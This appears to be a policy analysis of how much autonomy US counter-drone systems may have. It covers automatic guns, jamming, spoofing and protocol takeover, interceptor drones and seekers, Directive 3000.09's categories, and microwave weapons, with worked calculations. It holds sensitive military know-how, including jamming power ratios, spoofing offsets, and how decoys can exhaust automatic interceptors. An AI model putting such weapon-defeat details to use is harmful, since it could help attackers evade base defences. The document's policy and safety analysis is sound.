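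Ukraine offers the strongest recent combat example. On October 5, 2026, a Ukrainian Air Force spokesman said that robotic machine-gun turrets had shot down Russian jet-powered drones (austereaero newsletter, *Ukraine Is Using AI-Controlled Machine Guns to Shoot Down Jet-Powered Drones*). One such turret, Sky Sentinel, calculates a target's path and when and where to engage it. More than a dozen AI-driven turrets are deployed near Kyiv (NV, *How Ukrainian AI-guided robotic turrets down Russian jet drones with shrapnel clouds*, 2026).

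At an assumed 300 miles an hour, a jet drone covers 1.5 kilometers in about 11 seconds. Even one such drone would leave almost no time for a person to approve the shot after the system had tracked it. But the claim of success comes from one of the combatants, and it doesn't prove that the turrets fired without human approval. An operator could have selected the drone on a distant radar and let the turret time the shot automatically.

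### When approval is not the bottleneck

Most radars at the 10th Mountain's bases had a range of only four miles. A Shahed-136 flying at 115 miles an hour takes about two minutes to fly that far, yet Pettyjohn and Campbell write that crews had less than a minute to respond. Terrain and low flight probably explain some of the difference. Crews at Al-Asad, a base on flatter ground with radars that could detect drones at 12 miles, intercepted 39 in a row. Better sensors helped them do this while they were still identifying and engaging drones by hand.

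People can also fail before any decision to fire. In January 2024, a drone killed three soldiers at Tower 22, a base in Jordan. The base's radar detected the drone, but according to the final investigation, the crew failed to assess the track and dismissed it with explanations such as "possibly birds or trash." An automatic gun with suitable criteria might have saved the soldiers, but it might also have shot down a US surveillance drone that was landing at the time. Software that kept sounding an alarm until someone checked the unidentified track would have addressed the investigators' criticism with much less risk.

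Sometimes a base doesn't have enough ammunition. The 10th Mountain Division moved its scarce Coyote interceptors between bases almost daily. If a base has 12 interceptors and 20 drones are coming, its other weapons must stop at least eight of them, however quickly anyone approves the launches. If the software fires two interceptors at each drone to be safe, it will run out after six drones. A commander with so few interceptors may want more time to decide which drones to fire them at.

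Limits on a base's authority can also cause delay. In *Countering Swarms* (2022), published in a US military journal, Bell argued that domestic law kept bases from detecting and stopping drones early enough. Hegseth's 2025 guidance has since loosened some of the Pentagon's own limits. Where a base still lacks authority to act beyond a certain line, an automatic system can't fire any sooner than a person could.

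### Decoys and automatic fire

An enemy who works out what makes a base fire automatically can choose what the base fires at. Suppose the base has 24 interceptors and its software launches two at any track that meets its criteria. The enemy sends 12 foam drones without warheads, flying at a speed and on a course that meet those criteria. The base fires all 24 interceptors at them and has none left when the armed drones arrive five minutes later. Pettyjohn and Campbell describe a similar use of decoys on the ground in Ukraine, where wooden copies of military equipment draw expensive Russian munitions.

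A person may do no better than software against the first few decoys, since they look the same on radar as real drones. But an officer who hears that the wreckage is foam can stop launching interceptors and order the guns to handle the rest. Software could do this only if its designers had given it a way to receive that report. Decoys use up an operator's time, however. At eight seconds each, approving fire on those 12 decoys would take 96 seconds, which could be all the time the crew had for the real attack.

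Enemies can also exploit the criteria themselves. Militias in Iraq and Syria identified the corridors US aircraft used for landing and sent drones along them. Excluding those corridors from an automatic zone would leave them open to drones, but including them would put landing aircraft at risk. An enemy could also send single drones at different speeds and heights over several weeks and note which ones drew fire.

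Commanders can limit the damage by using guns before interceptors, changing the criteria often and capping the number of interceptors that software may launch by itself. With a cap of 12, the software would use no more than half of the base's interceptors on the foam drones. In a real saturation attack, though, it could reach the same cap within the first minute. The remaining launches would then have to wait for an operator, who can approve seven a minute on the assumptions used here.

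## The case for automating jamming and takeover first

A jammer uses no ammunition, so a base that jams 12 foam decoys can still jam the armed drones that follow. If the software picks the wrong target, the crew can switch the jammer off, and a friendly drone that is still in the air gets its signal back. Supporters of grading autonomy by effect would therefore let software act alone where a mistake means a lost signal, and have people decide when to use explosives and bullets.

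Suppose software at a busy base engages 1,000 tracks a year and is wrong about ten of them. If it always used a jammer, ten friendly or civilian drones would lose contact with their pilots, and most would probably hover, land or fly home. If it always used missiles, it could destroy ten aircraft, one of which might have people aboard. If the level of autonomy permitted depends on the weapon's effect, operators can save their limited attention for engagements where a mistake can't be undone.

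Jammers need automation less than guns do. One transmission can cover every drone on a frequency band, so an operator could jam a raid of 20 drones with a single eight-second decision. The argument for automating guns, that operators may be too slow to approve shots at many drones one by one, mostly doesn't apply to jammers. Automatic jamming would still help when a crew is inattentive or a drone appears at very close range.

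Current policy supports only part of this proposal. Directive 3000.09 places fewer restrictions on automatic jammers than on guns. But according to the Department of War, the guidance for US bases that Hegseth signed in December 2025 makes all types of counter-drone system available to commanders. The published summary contains no instruction to try jamming before shooting.

### How jamming works

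A drone's receiver has to pick its pilot's signal out of background noise. A jammer transmits on the same frequencies and raises the noise until the receiver can no longer decode the commands. Success depends on how strong the jammer is at the drone compared with the pilot's controller. In open air, with similar antennas, the ratio is:

jammer's power ÷ controller's power × (controller's distance ÷ jammer's distance)²

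Suppose the pilot has a one-watt controller four kilometers from the drone, and the base has a ten-watt jammer one kilometer from it. At the drone, the jamming signal is 10 × 16, or 160, times as strong as the pilot's. If the control link hops around a band eight times as wide as its signal, the jammer has to spread its power across the whole band, which cuts the ratio to 20. That would still overwhelm many links. The ratio is lowest just after launch, when the drone is close to its pilot, and rises as the drone nears the base.

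When a base jams a drone's control link, the pilot may still be able to watch the drone's video as it flies on, but not steer it. The video goes to a receiver beside the pilot, which may be too far away for the base to jam.

Satellite navigation is easier to jam because its signals come from about 20,000 kilometers away and are very faint when they arrive. A small transmitter can drown them out over a wide area.

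A jammed drone follows its fail-safe, a set of instructions for lost signals. A commercial quadcopter may hover, land or return to its launch point. Returning usually requires satellite navigation, so a jammer that blocks both the control and navigation signals may leave the drone drifting with the wind. An attack drone may continue toward its target, using motion sensors to estimate its position. A heading error of one degree would put it about 175 meters off course after ten kilometers, so it could miss a particular fuel tank but would probably still hit the surrounding base.

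### Spoofing and takeover

A navigation receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of several satellites' signals. A spoofer broadcasts slightly stronger imitations of those signals with altered timing, and an error of one microsecond corresponds to about 300 meters. If the false signals place a drone 300 meters north of its route, its autopilot will steer it 300 meters south. Spoofing works poorly when a pilot is steering by camera, and encrypted military navigation signals are much harder to imitate.

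Takeover is the most precise of the three methods. Software monitors the control link, identifies its protocol (the format in which the controller and drone exchange commands), and sends valid commands, such as an order to land at a chosen spot. A friendly drone nearby that uses a different protocol should be unaffected. But takeover works only if the software has already been programmed to handle the protocol. A new drone model, an update or strong encryption can defeat it, and the drone then keeps flying.

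### What the military has fielded

The Navy's DRAKE, a backpack jammer that attacks drones' control links, came from technology for blocking radio-controlled roadside bombs, according to the Congressional Research Service. Those bomb jammers are a useful precedent for automatic jamming, because a jammer protecting a convoy has to work before anyone knows where the bomb is. The Army and Air Force first bought the handheld Dronebuster in 2017. The Marine Corps mounts the Modi 2 jammer on L-MADIS, a pair of light vehicles that reportedly brought down an Iranian drone in the Persian Gulf in 2019.

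The Air Force's NINJA performs more of the engagement sequence. It uses the radio traffic between a drone and its pilot to detect, track, locate, identify and defeat the drone. The Air Force secretary told Congress in 2023 that it was installed at 99 locations.

The public record is much less clear about which steps run without a person. With a handheld jammer, a soldier presumably finds the drone, points the device and starts transmitting, while the electronics generate the noise. In a larger system, software can match the jamming pattern to the drone's radio, and it probably has to, because a person could not follow a link that changes frequency many times a second. The system may still need an operator's approval to transmit, however, and neither NINJA nor the jammer in the Army's LIDS is confirmed to start jamming without it.

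A crew that allowed automatic jamming would have to make most of its decisions beforehand. It would set the frequencies, the power, the permitted antenna directions and the maximum length of each transmission, and list friendly links to avoid. Against a camera drone over a crowded parking lot, the crew might jam only the control link, so that the drone could still fly home by satellite navigation.

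### What counts as non-lethal

Jamming and spoofing fit the directive's exemption for non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects because they use radio signals rather than impact or explosion. They also count as weapons in ordinary Pentagon usage. The Department of Defense's *Electronic Warfare (EW) Policy* (2014) refers to "electronic attack (EA) weapon systems." Takeover is also non-kinetic, but the directive may exclude it as a cyberspace capability.

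The exemption requires weapons to comply with a separate directive on non-lethal weapons, which may not cover an automatic jammer. FAS's *DoD Policy on Non-Lethal Weapons, and Other New Directives* says that directive doesn't apply to cyber operations or electronic warfare, though the Department of Defense text refers to "specific" electronic warfare capabilities, which sounds narrower. The most sensible reading is that the directive adds no conditions where it doesn't apply. The opposite reading would exclude from the exemption many of the electronic attacks that the 2012 version of Directive 3000.09 gave as its example.

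The non-lethal weapons directive is still the best guide to what the Department means by "non-lethal." It covers weapons explicitly designed and primarily used to incapacitate people or equipment immediately while "minimizing fatalities," permanent injury and unwanted damage. The definition therefore depends on the weapon's purpose, so a weapon can qualify even if it sometimes kills.

Suppose an automatic jammer makes a 20-pound drone fall from a hover 100 meters above a parade. Without air resistance, the drone would hit the ground at almost 100 miles an hour. It could kill someone, yet the jammer would still be non-lethal by this definition because nobody designed it to kill. The non-lethal label, though accurate, therefore gives the people below very little protection.

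The test is harder to apply when the drone carries explosives. Jamming may cut a drone off from its pilot without disabling the warhead, and a Shahed that misses the fuel tanks by 175 meters may hit a barracks. Takeover can land an armed drone gently, but bomb-disposal specialists then have to deal with a live charge. These risks are usually worth taking if the drone is attacking, because a gun would also drop the warhead somewhere and doing nothing would let it reach its target. They count more heavily against automatic action when the software may be wrong or the drone is only taking photographs.

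A grading system should therefore account for both what the effector does to the drone and where the drone is likely to end up. A commander could allow automatic takeover of familiar commercial models over open ground, but require a person's approval to jam any drone above a crowd.

### Harm to other receivers

A jammer can affect every receiver in its path that uses the same frequencies, but the claim of lower risk assumes that a mistake affects only one drone. Signal strength falls with the square of distance, so a jammer with 100 times the power it needs at one kilometer can block similar receivers at ten kilometers. If it transmits in all directions, the affected area is 100 times as large. That area could include friendly drones, soldiers' radios and an ambulance that relies on satellite navigation.

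Automatic jamming could also affect the base's own interceptors. If an operator controls an interceptor by radio, jamming that band might cut the link needed to call it off, so a supposedly low-risk weapon could disable the safeguard on a more dangerous one. Spoofing may do more harm than jamming, because a jammed navigation receiver usually indicates that it has lost its signal, while a spoofed one may show a false position with no warning.

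False alarms near Reagan National Airport in March 2025 showed that such harm can reach airliners. Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system that exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft and tells pilots to climb or descend if one gets too close. Representatives Rick Larsen and Bennie Thompson wrote in an April letter (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) that airline and Coast Guard crews had received ten false instructions from this system and that three aircraft had broken off their landings.

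The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) analyzed the radio spectrum and traced the alerts to Secret Service counter-drone equipment at a nearby military site, according to the letter. The FAA had approved the equipment for particular frequencies, with filters to prevent interference in neighboring bands. It found that the Secret Service had operated outside those limits. The FAA had also received no notice that the equipment would be on.

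At a hearing, Senator Ted Cruz gave a similar account but said that the Navy was also involved. He said that tests on March 1 had used the same band as the collision warnings and affected at least a dozen flights, despite an earlier FAA warning. The FAA's acting head confirmed his account, according to Shepardson (2025), *Secret Service, Navy Counter-Drone Technology Testing Led to Faulty Cockpit Alerts*. The Secret Service denied involvement while an investigation was still under way, according to FLYING's *Secret Service Denies Involvement in False TCAS Alerts*. The FAA's findings are probably the better evidence because they rest on measurements of the signals.

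The incident is weaker evidence about automatic jamming in particular. Larsen and Thompson were still asking whether the equipment detected drones or stopped them, so it may have been a radar, and there is no claim in either account that software turned it on. But the alerts are evidence that an electronic mistake can do more than interrupt a signal, because a false instruction to climb could send one airliner toward another. They also suggest that a person's approval is a poor safeguard against interference if that person ignores or doesn't know the approved limits. A lock that kept the transmitter within its assigned frequencies would have been more useful than a second operator.

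### Spectrum approval and Project Spectrum Strike

Automatic jammers that qualify for the exemption skip senior review, so permission to use their frequencies is one of the most important outside checks on them. In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission must evaluate counter-drone systems that use radio waves, according to the Congressional Research Service. The military must also coordinate with the FAA on guidance that could affect aviation safety. The FAA has reportedly analyzed each potential location separately, which makes sense because a jammer that is harmless in a desert may be dangerous beside a runway.

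These checks are slow. *Project Spectrum Strike*, a 2026 prize competition from the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), describes a manual, paper-based process for authorizing spectrum use that can take 75 to 180 days. DIU wants software that cuts this to less than five days by reading application forms, modeling how signals spread over terrain, and sending requests to the right agencies. Units could also submit routine requests with one click from a library of approved activities, but only for activities that posed no significant risk outside military property, which would probably exclude a jammer beside a city.

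AI agents would sort the requests, approve some low-risk ones and flag dangerous interference for a person to review. The safety check, as well as the weapon, would then use automation. If the software wrongly classified an automatic jammer's frequencies as low risk, the jammer could interfere with aircraft whenever a drone appeared, even if it identified every drone correctly and stayed within its approved settings.

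DIU recognizes this danger and requires the software to miss no critical interference with flight safety or satellite navigation. Testers would have trouble proving that it meets this standard. Even if it caught every problem in 300 independent test cases, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 1 percent at the 95 percent confidence level. DIU planned to use simulated data from an Army brigade, and the test would be more informative if it included many jammers near busy airports.

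Counter-drone systems were added to the project later. Hegseth's September 2026 memo directs the Department to help add their spectrum needs to the software, according to *Pentagon Orders Faster Counter-Drone Approvals to Defend US Airspace* (2026). The Pentagon's chief information officer is also to recommend faster ways to handle requests for these systems. Faster approval would help a base get a jammer before an attack instead of months afterward. But the Department should save time on the paperwork, not on the analysis of each site.

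### Drones with no signal to attack

Better radios make drones harder to jam. Military Embedded Systems' *From single-band fragility to adaptive spectrum control* (2026) explains that drones that depend on one band fail sharply when that band degrades, while those with adaptive radios can keep working. A jammer can respond by covering more frequencies, but this spreads its power more thinly and affects more bystanders.

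Other drones avoid the problem because they need no radio link. Some unwind a thin fiber-optic cable as they fly, which carries the pilot's commands to the drone and video back. Others steer with onboard cameras and software. The table is based on how each method works, and individual drones may combine several kinds of guidance.

| How the drone is guided | Jamming the control link | Jamming or spoofing navigation | Takeover |
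|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot using radio | Often works | May disrupt hovering or the return home | Works if the software knows the protocol and can get past any encryption |
| Preset route using satellites | No effect | May send it off course | No effect |
| Pilot using radio, then onboard vision near the target | Works only before vision takes over | Little effect near the target | Works only before vision takes over |
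| Pilot using fiber-optic cable | No effect | Little effect if the pilot steers by video | No effect |

Fiber-optic drones can also evade sensors that detect control signals, so an automatic jammer triggered by those signals may never switch on. Against a drone with onboard vision, a jammer must break the control link before the drone locks onto its target. If the drone locks on from 500 meters away, a jammer with a range of 400 meters can't reach it in time. A jammer with a range of two kilometers can act over the 1,500 meters before lock-on, which takes a drone flying at 25 meters a second about a minute to cover.

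Computer vision is already on the market. The Department of War says the Pentagon's counter-drone task force awarded a contract worth up to $500 million for AI-enabled systems that use it, including interceptors and midrange strike drones. The Pentagon cannot safely assume that adversaries won't buy similar technology, though the contract is not evidence of how many enemy drones have it.

The military is also testing other ways to stop drones at home. Northern Command's Falcon Peak exercise in September 2026 included trials of interceptor drones, shotgun-based systems and sensors, but no separate trial of jamming or takeover, according to *What's unique about Northcom's Falcon Peak 26.2 counter-drone exercise* (Vincent, 2026). The command may test jammers elsewhere, so their absence does not mean it has given up on them. But jamming and takeover should appeal most over US territory, where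 falling bullets and missiles are hardest to accept, and even there the command wants physical weapons available.

A base that automates jamming first therefore still has to decide who may fire when jamming fails, and the operator may have less time to approve the shot. In the earlier example of a drone detected at 1.5 kilometers, the operator had 17.5 seconds to decide. If the crew waits ten seconds to see whether jamming works, only 7.5 seconds remain, and an eight-second approval comes too late. To fire a gun or interceptor in time, the operator would have to start checking the target as soon as the jammer switched on.

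## Whether the human decision can end at launch: interceptor drones and guided munitions

An interceptor drone can stay in the air for more than a minute after an operator approves its launch. Merops, a truck-mounted system that the Army bought in large numbers in 2026, launches a small winged interceptor called Surveyor. Surveyor flies at up to 280 kilometers an hour, according to industry figures in Army Times' *US Army turns to Ukraine-tested drones to counter Iranian UAV threat* (2026). If a Shahed is ten kilometers away and approaching at 120 miles an hour when the Surveyor takes off, the two will meet about 76 seconds later. In that time, a helicopter flying at 150 miles an hour could travel five kilometers and be beside the Shahed at impact.

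Some people think that whoever approves the launch also approves the hit, because that person has chosen the target and the interceptor only carries out the choice, as homing missiles have done for decades. Ending the decision at launch also lets a small crew fight a large raid. An operator who had to follow interceptors one at a time, for 76 seconds each, would need about 25 minutes to deal with 20 drones.

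Others think a person should decide separately whether to hit the target, or at least have a working way to call off the hit. The operator approved a track on a screen, but the interceptor may find a different object when it arrives. It is hard to hold a person responsible for hitting something they never saw.

Even officials who insist on human approval may mean only that a human must approve the launch. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, then a division chief in the Pentagon's joint counter-drone office, said that policy required a human "at some point to authorize the engagement." An approval 76 seconds before impact would satisfy that requirement. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, said he was "simply wrong" because the policy required no such approval.

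### From launch to impact

Once the operator has selected the Shahed's track and approved the launch, command software calculates where the two aircraft should meet and sends the interceptor there. For most of the flight the interceptor itself can't detect the Shahed, so a ground radar keeps measuring the Shahed's position and a radio link sends corrections to the interceptor.

The operator's choice still determines where the interceptor flies at this stage, as long as the track is good. Pettyjohn and Campbell write that fire-control radars can follow several targets accurately but detect small ones only at short range and can mistake clutter for a target. If the radar confuses the Shahed with a passing helicopter, the corrections will steer the interceptor toward the helicopter.

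Near the expected meeting point, the interceptor turns on its seeker, which may be a camera, a heat sensor or a small radar. Software searches the seeker's view, picks an object and locks onto it. From then on, the software determines the target, because the interceptor steers toward whatever it has locked onto. If the seeker turns on 500 meters from the Shahed, an interceptor approaching head-on has less than four seconds left to fly. A person could still call it off over the link, but would have to notice a wrong lock and react within that time.

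The Surveyor can then hit the Shahed directly or explode beside it. Its 4.4-pound warhead can disable a drone even with a near miss, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Pentagon Deploys Merops Drone Interceptor System to Counter Iranian Shahed Threat*. A friendly drone flying close to the Shahed could therefore be disabled too.

Some weapons lock onto a target before launch, so the munition doesn't select one in flight. A soldier firing a Stinger normally waits for the missile's seeker to lock on before pulling the trigger, and can check what the missile is pointing at. Locking on after launch allows a much longer range, because the seeker doesn't have to detect the target from the ground, but nobody can check the lock before launch.

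### The homing-munition clause

The Department of Defense's directive covers guided munitions "capable of automated target selection." An interceptor whose seeker can select targets automatically therefore falls under the directive even if a person approves every launch.

The directive conditionally allows the human decision to end at launch. It classifies fire-and-forget and lock-on-after-launch munitions as semi-autonomous if procedures maximize the chance that, when the seeker turns on, the only targets in its "acquisition basket" are ones an operator selected. The basket is the volume of air in which the seeker can find a target.

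For a Merops crew, the procedures might include launching only at a track that the radar has recently confirmed, turning the seeker on late, and keeping friendly drones out of the area. The crew could also program the seeker to ignore objects of the wrong size or speed.

The condition is weaker than it sounds because "maximize" sets no minimum. A crew could argue that it had complied if it cut the chance of a wrong lock from 40 percent to 30 percent and had no better procedure available. The condition also covers only the moment when the seeker turns on. If a seeker loses the Shahed in a cloud and searches again, it may find something that wasn't in its search area the first time, and the directive doesn't explain how to treat the second search.

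A semi-autonomous weapon also does not need a way for operators to stop it, unlike an operator-supervised one. An interceptor that nobody can call back may therefore qualify for the lighter approval process, as long as a person selected its target and the crew followed suitable procedures. Scharre notes in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) that the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon did not change substantively in 2023.

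### What a 20-degree seeker can see

The width of a seeker's view at a given distance is:

2 × distance × tangent of half the viewing angle

A seeker with a 20-degree field of view covers a circle about 88 meters across at a range of 250 meters, 176 meters across at 500 meters, and 353 meters across at one kilometer.

If the seeker can't tell friendly drones from enemy ones and locks onto an object in its view at random, the chance of a wrong lock is 50 percent with one friendly drone in view beside the Shahed and 75 percent with three.

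Friendly drones are usually more spread out than that. Suppose they are scattered at random over one square kilometer, at the Shahed's height, and the seeker ignores anything more than 500 meters away. At that height its view takes in about 44,000 square meters, so each friendly drone has a 4.4 percent chance of being in it. If *q* is that chance and *n* is the number of friendly drones, the chance of a wrong lock is:

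1 − [1 − (1 − *q*)^(*n* + 1)] ÷ [(*n* + 1) × *q*]

| Friendly drones in the square kilometer | Chance that at least one is in view at 500 m | Chance of a wrong lock at 500 m | Chance of a wrong lock at 250 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 2% | 0.5% |
| 5 | 20% | 10% | 3% |
| 10 | 36% | 19% | 5% |
| 20 | 59% | 34% | 10% |

Turning the seeker on at 250 meters instead of 500 cuts the risk sharply because its view covers only a quarter of the area. But the ground radar must then guide the interceptor more precisely, because the seeker will find the Shahed only if it is within 44 meters of the center of the view, rather than 88. Turning the seeker on later also leaves an interceptor approaching head-on only two seconds to correct its course.

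Real seekers should do better than a random choice. A seeker that accepted only objects within 20 meters of the target position predicted by the radar would reduce the risk with 20 friendly drones to about 1 percent. This works only if the prediction is that accurate, which depends on the radar and on how recently it updated the interceptor.

However, friendly drones may be concentrated near the targets rather than scattered at random. If a base launches 20 interceptors at 20 Shaheds, the interceptors converge on the raid, and each one may appear in another's view. The risk of hitting a friendly drone could be highest during a mass attack, when the crew has the least time to watch. Friendly drones might solve this by identifying themselves, but whether they can do so reliably enough is a separate question.

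### A second look before the hit

If the interceptor has a camera, an operator could approve the launch first and then the hit. But the operator may not be able to see much, so this arrangement may be less safe than it sounds.

In a head-on approach, an operator who needs eight seconds to decide must start when the interceptor is about a kilometer from a Shahed. If the interceptor's camera has a 20-degree view and a picture 640 pixels wide, the Shahed, whose wings span about 2.5 meters, is fewer than five pixels wide at that distance. A light airplane would be perhaps four times as wide, which would help somewhat in telling them apart, but a friendly drone of the Shahed's size would look much the same. By the time the Shahed is 18 pixels wide, the interceptor is 250 meters away and will hit it in two seconds.

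Approaching from behind would give the operator much more time, because the Surveyor would gain on the Shahed at only 24 meters a second. The operator could start the eight-second check when the Shahed was about 200 meters away and almost 24 pixels wide. But the Surveyor would need about 21 seconds to close the last 500 meters, and in that time the Shahed would fly another 1.1 kilometers toward the base.

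A zoom camera would also help, though its narrower view makes the target harder to find. A second look seems worth requiring for slow drones detected early when other aircraft are nearby. For a fast drone detected late, a second look would probably become the rushed formality that critics of shot-by-shot approval describe, and keeping friendly aircraft away would protect them better.

### Interceptors and rockets compared

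The weapons in the table differ mainly in how much they do after launch and whether a person can stop them. The descriptions of Roadrunner, Anvil and DroneHunter come from their makers, so an independent test might find that they do less than advertised.

| Weapon | What it does after launch | How a person can stop the hit |
|---|---|---|
| Coyote Block 2C | Follows ground radar, then homes with its own seeker; can reportedly loiter and attack again | Presumably by radio command |
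| Roadrunner | Flies out on jet engines and homes on the target | Order it to return and land for reuse |
| Anvil | Flies to the target and rams it | Reject the target after seeing the drone's video |
| DroneHunter | Chases the target with its own radar and fires a net | Call it off before it fires the net |
| Merops Surveyor | Homes on the target with onboard sensors | Probably by radio command, if the link still works |
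| APKWS rocket | Steers toward a laser spot on the target | Move the beam away or switch it off |

Roadrunner, built by the defense company Anduril, most clearly separates launching from striking. If it works as advertised, a crew can launch it at an uncertain track, learn more while it flies, and recall it if the object turns out to be friendly. Calling off a one-way interceptor costs more because the interceptor is usually lost. A commander could still afford to lose some at about $15,000 each, the price Army Times gives for Merops. The crew would also need a safe place for the discarded interceptor and its warhead to come down.

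DroneHunter, made by Fortem Technologies, limits damage by catching its target in a net. A friendly drone caught this way might survive, although one too heavy for the interceptor to carry could fall. People who think a weapon's permitted autonomy should depend on its effects could reasonably let a net-armed interceptor complete an attack without a second approval, but require one for an interceptor with a warhead.

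The APKWS (Advanced Precision Kill Weapon System) is a 70mm rocket with a laser-guidance kit. Someone or something must shine a laser on the drone, and the rocket steers toward the reflected light rather than searching for a target itself. Whoever or whatever aims the laser therefore remains responsible for the target until the rocket arrives. If a person is aiming and sees a mistake, they may be able to pull the rocket off the target by moving the beam into empty sky, but in the last fraction of a second the rocket won't have room to turn.

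Holding the laser beam steady is difficult. At two kilometers, an aiming error of one milliradian, about a seventeenth of a degree, moves the spot two meters, which is enough to miss a Shahed's body. A camera tracker can usually hold the spot better than a person can. The beam also limits the rate of fire. If aiming and flight take ten seconds per drone, one laser can guide rockets against six drones a minute.

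When a software tracker aims the laser, it is unclear whether the directive covers the rocket. The directive exempts munitions "manually guided by the operator," such as laser-guided and wire-guided ones. A rocket that follows a laser beam aimed by hand clearly fits this exemption. If software aims the beam, the rocket is still laser-guided, but nobody is guiding it manually. The ambiguity hardly matters if a person selected the drone, because the weapon would then be semi-autonomous anyway. If software also selected the drone, exempting the weapon as manually guided would defeat the directive's purpose.

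### Interceptors in Europe and the Middle East

Merops reached US forces through an urgent request from the U.S. Army's command for Europe and Africa, which wanted a cheap, mobile defense after drones crossed into NATO territory. An Army team watched live demonstrations of the system. The War Zone's *Cheap interceptor drones proven in Ukraine protected U.S. troops against Iranian Shaheds* shows US soldiers launching Surveyors at a training ground in Poland on November 18, 2025.

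The 2026 war with Iran turned the small Merops interceptor program into a large one. Army Secretary Daniel Driscoll said the Army bought 13,000 of the interceptors within about eight days of the war starting, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Army Deploys Ukraine-Tested Merops Interceptor at Scale to Counter Iranian Shahed Drones*. Defence Blog's *Eric Schmidt’s drone killer is now protecting U.S. troops in Germany* reported that the military sent 10,000 of them to the Middle East within five days of the start of operations. The War Zone credits them with protecting US troops there from Shaheds.

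Purchases and shipments are much better documented than results. Inside Unmanned Systems reports interception rates of up to 95 percent against Shahed-type drones, but doesn't explain who measured them or how. The 95 percent figure may also describe only the best unit or the best week. Pettyjohn and Campbell warn that the Pentagon often tests counter-drone prototypes against unrealistic copies of enemy drones, which creates false confidence.

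Even if the 95 percent interception rate is accurate, it does not measure how often Surveyors attack the wrong aircraft, which is the most important safety question. If one launch in 500 ended in a wrong lock, 10,000 launches would produce 20 wrong locks, and the interception rate could still be 95 percent. Judging whether the human decision can safely end at launch would require the Army to publish how often Surveyors locked onto something other than the approved target and how often crews called off a Surveyor.

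The military has also relied on guided rockets. In June 2025, the United States diverted a shipment of anti-drone rockets meant for Ukraine to its own forces in the Middle East, according to Pettyjohn and Campbell. They want the Pentagon to buy more cheap rocket interceptors, such as APKWS, for reasons of supply and cost. Rockets guided by a beam that a person holds on the target would also keep a human in control for longer than most interceptor drones do.

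### When the link fails

A radio link is most likely to fail near the target, when a person might want to call the interceptor off. Suppose a Shahed carries a one-watt jammer and the base controls its interceptor with a ten-watt transmitter from six kilometers away. When the interceptor is 500 meters from the Shahed, the jamming signal reaching it is about 14 times as strong as the base's signal, assuming similar antennas. Frequency hopping and directional antennas can reduce the jammer's advantage, and Merops reportedly has some protection against jamming.

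An interceptor that loses its link can break off, continue toward the target the operator selected, or look for another one. Until 2023, the Department of Defense's directive had a sentence on lost links that banned only the search for a new target, so an interceptor could finish the attack it had started. The current definitions have much the same effect.

The directive's limits on the time and area of an engagement probably do more to restrain an interceptor that has lost contact. Once the interceptor exceeds those limits, it needs new instructions to continue, and it has to stop because it can't receive them without a link.

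Public descriptions of Merops don't settle what it does in this situation. Army Recognition's *U.S. Army deploys Merops interceptor drones to counter Iranian Shahed-136 swarm threat* reports that the Surveyor can fly autonomously or under an operator's control, which gives it some resilience to interference. Wikipedia's *Merops (weapon)* says it homes on its target by itself when an enemy jams its radio and satellite links, but a volunteer-edited page is weak evidence for such an important point. Even if the description is right, the Surveyor may still be semi-autonomous, because homing on a selected target is different from choosing one.

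Continuing without a link is reasonable for a second or two but soon becomes risky. If the Shahed turns 30 degrees just after the link fails, within two seconds it will be about 55 meters from its predicted position, still inside the view of a 20-degree seeker turned on at 500 meters. After ten seconds it will be about 280 meters away, far outside the view, and any object the seeker finds will be something else. A commander could therefore let an interceptor turn on its seeker only if the last radar update was less than two seconds old. An interceptor that had already locked onto the Shahed could finish the attack, because it would no longer depend on the radar.

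An enemy could defeat an interceptor that always broke off when jammed, so whether it continues should depend on the airspace. Over a front line that friendly aircraft avoid, the interceptor could continue. Near an airport it should break off, even though some drones will get through.

### Interceptors that choose after launch

Some interceptors could take off before anyone has selected a target. An interceptor circling above a base is still semi-autonomous if it waits for an operator to assign it a drone. It is autonomous if the operator orders it to attack any Shahed that crosses a certain line, because a type of drone is not a "specific target group." Scharre calls the 2023 definition of that term the directive's most significant clarification.

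A person who gives such an order does not approve a particular launch or hit, since the enemy drone may not be in the air yet. Nearly all the human judgment goes into setting limits on the interceptor. Scharre reads the directive as forbidding autonomous weapons without limits on time and area, so a commander would have to restrict the interceptor to, say, one valley for 20 minutes. The commander could also require it to return if it found nothing.

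US forces already have an interceptor that could raise this problem. In January 2026, Joint Interagency Task Force 401 awarded Perennial Autonomy, which makes Merops, a $5.2 million agreement for a drone called Bumblebee V2, according to the U.S. Army's *JIATF-401 acquires advanced kinetic counter-drone system to enhance warfighter lethality*. The task force describes the drone as a low-collateral weapon. It rams its target instead of using a warhead, which should put fewer bystanders at risk but doesn't help it choose the right target. Soldiers who tried Bumblebee's autonomous targeting in July 2026 thought it needed more work.

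An interceptor's classification can also change from semi-autonomous to autonomous during flight. If its target crashes before it arrives, it remains semi-autonomous if it switches to another drone in a group that the operator approved, but not if it switches to one that appeared later. The same limit applies to a Coyote that misses, loiters and attacks again. Designers could keep an interceptor semi-autonomous by making it carry the list of approved tracks and break off when it can't match what it detects to one of them.

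Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for updating the directive's categories rather than replacing them. A useful update for interceptors would limit how long and how far a munition may search after losing the target a person selected. Without that limit, two crews could give the same Surveyor very different freedom to search after launch and both call it semi-autonomous.

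## Whether a microwave weapon can spare friendly drones

A high-power microwave weapon aimed at the right target can still bring down several friendly drones, because the beam acts on every vulnerable circuit inside it. An interceptor that locks onto the wrong aircraft destroys only one. Wide-beam microwave weapons affect everything in an area, "whether friend or foe," according to GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2023). Approving a shot therefore means approving an attack on everything in the beam.

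A microwave beam may cover friendly drones that the radar has missed. These drones are fairly safe from a gun, which fires at a particular track, but not from the beam, and the operator can't protect them by studying the tracks more carefully.

Microwave weapons suit swarms better than guns or interceptors because one shot can stop many drones. As with jamming, one approval can cover a whole group, so this advantage gives only limited support to the case for wider autonomy. But a raid from many directions would still overload the operator, since a beam ten degrees wide covers only one thirty-sixth of the horizon.

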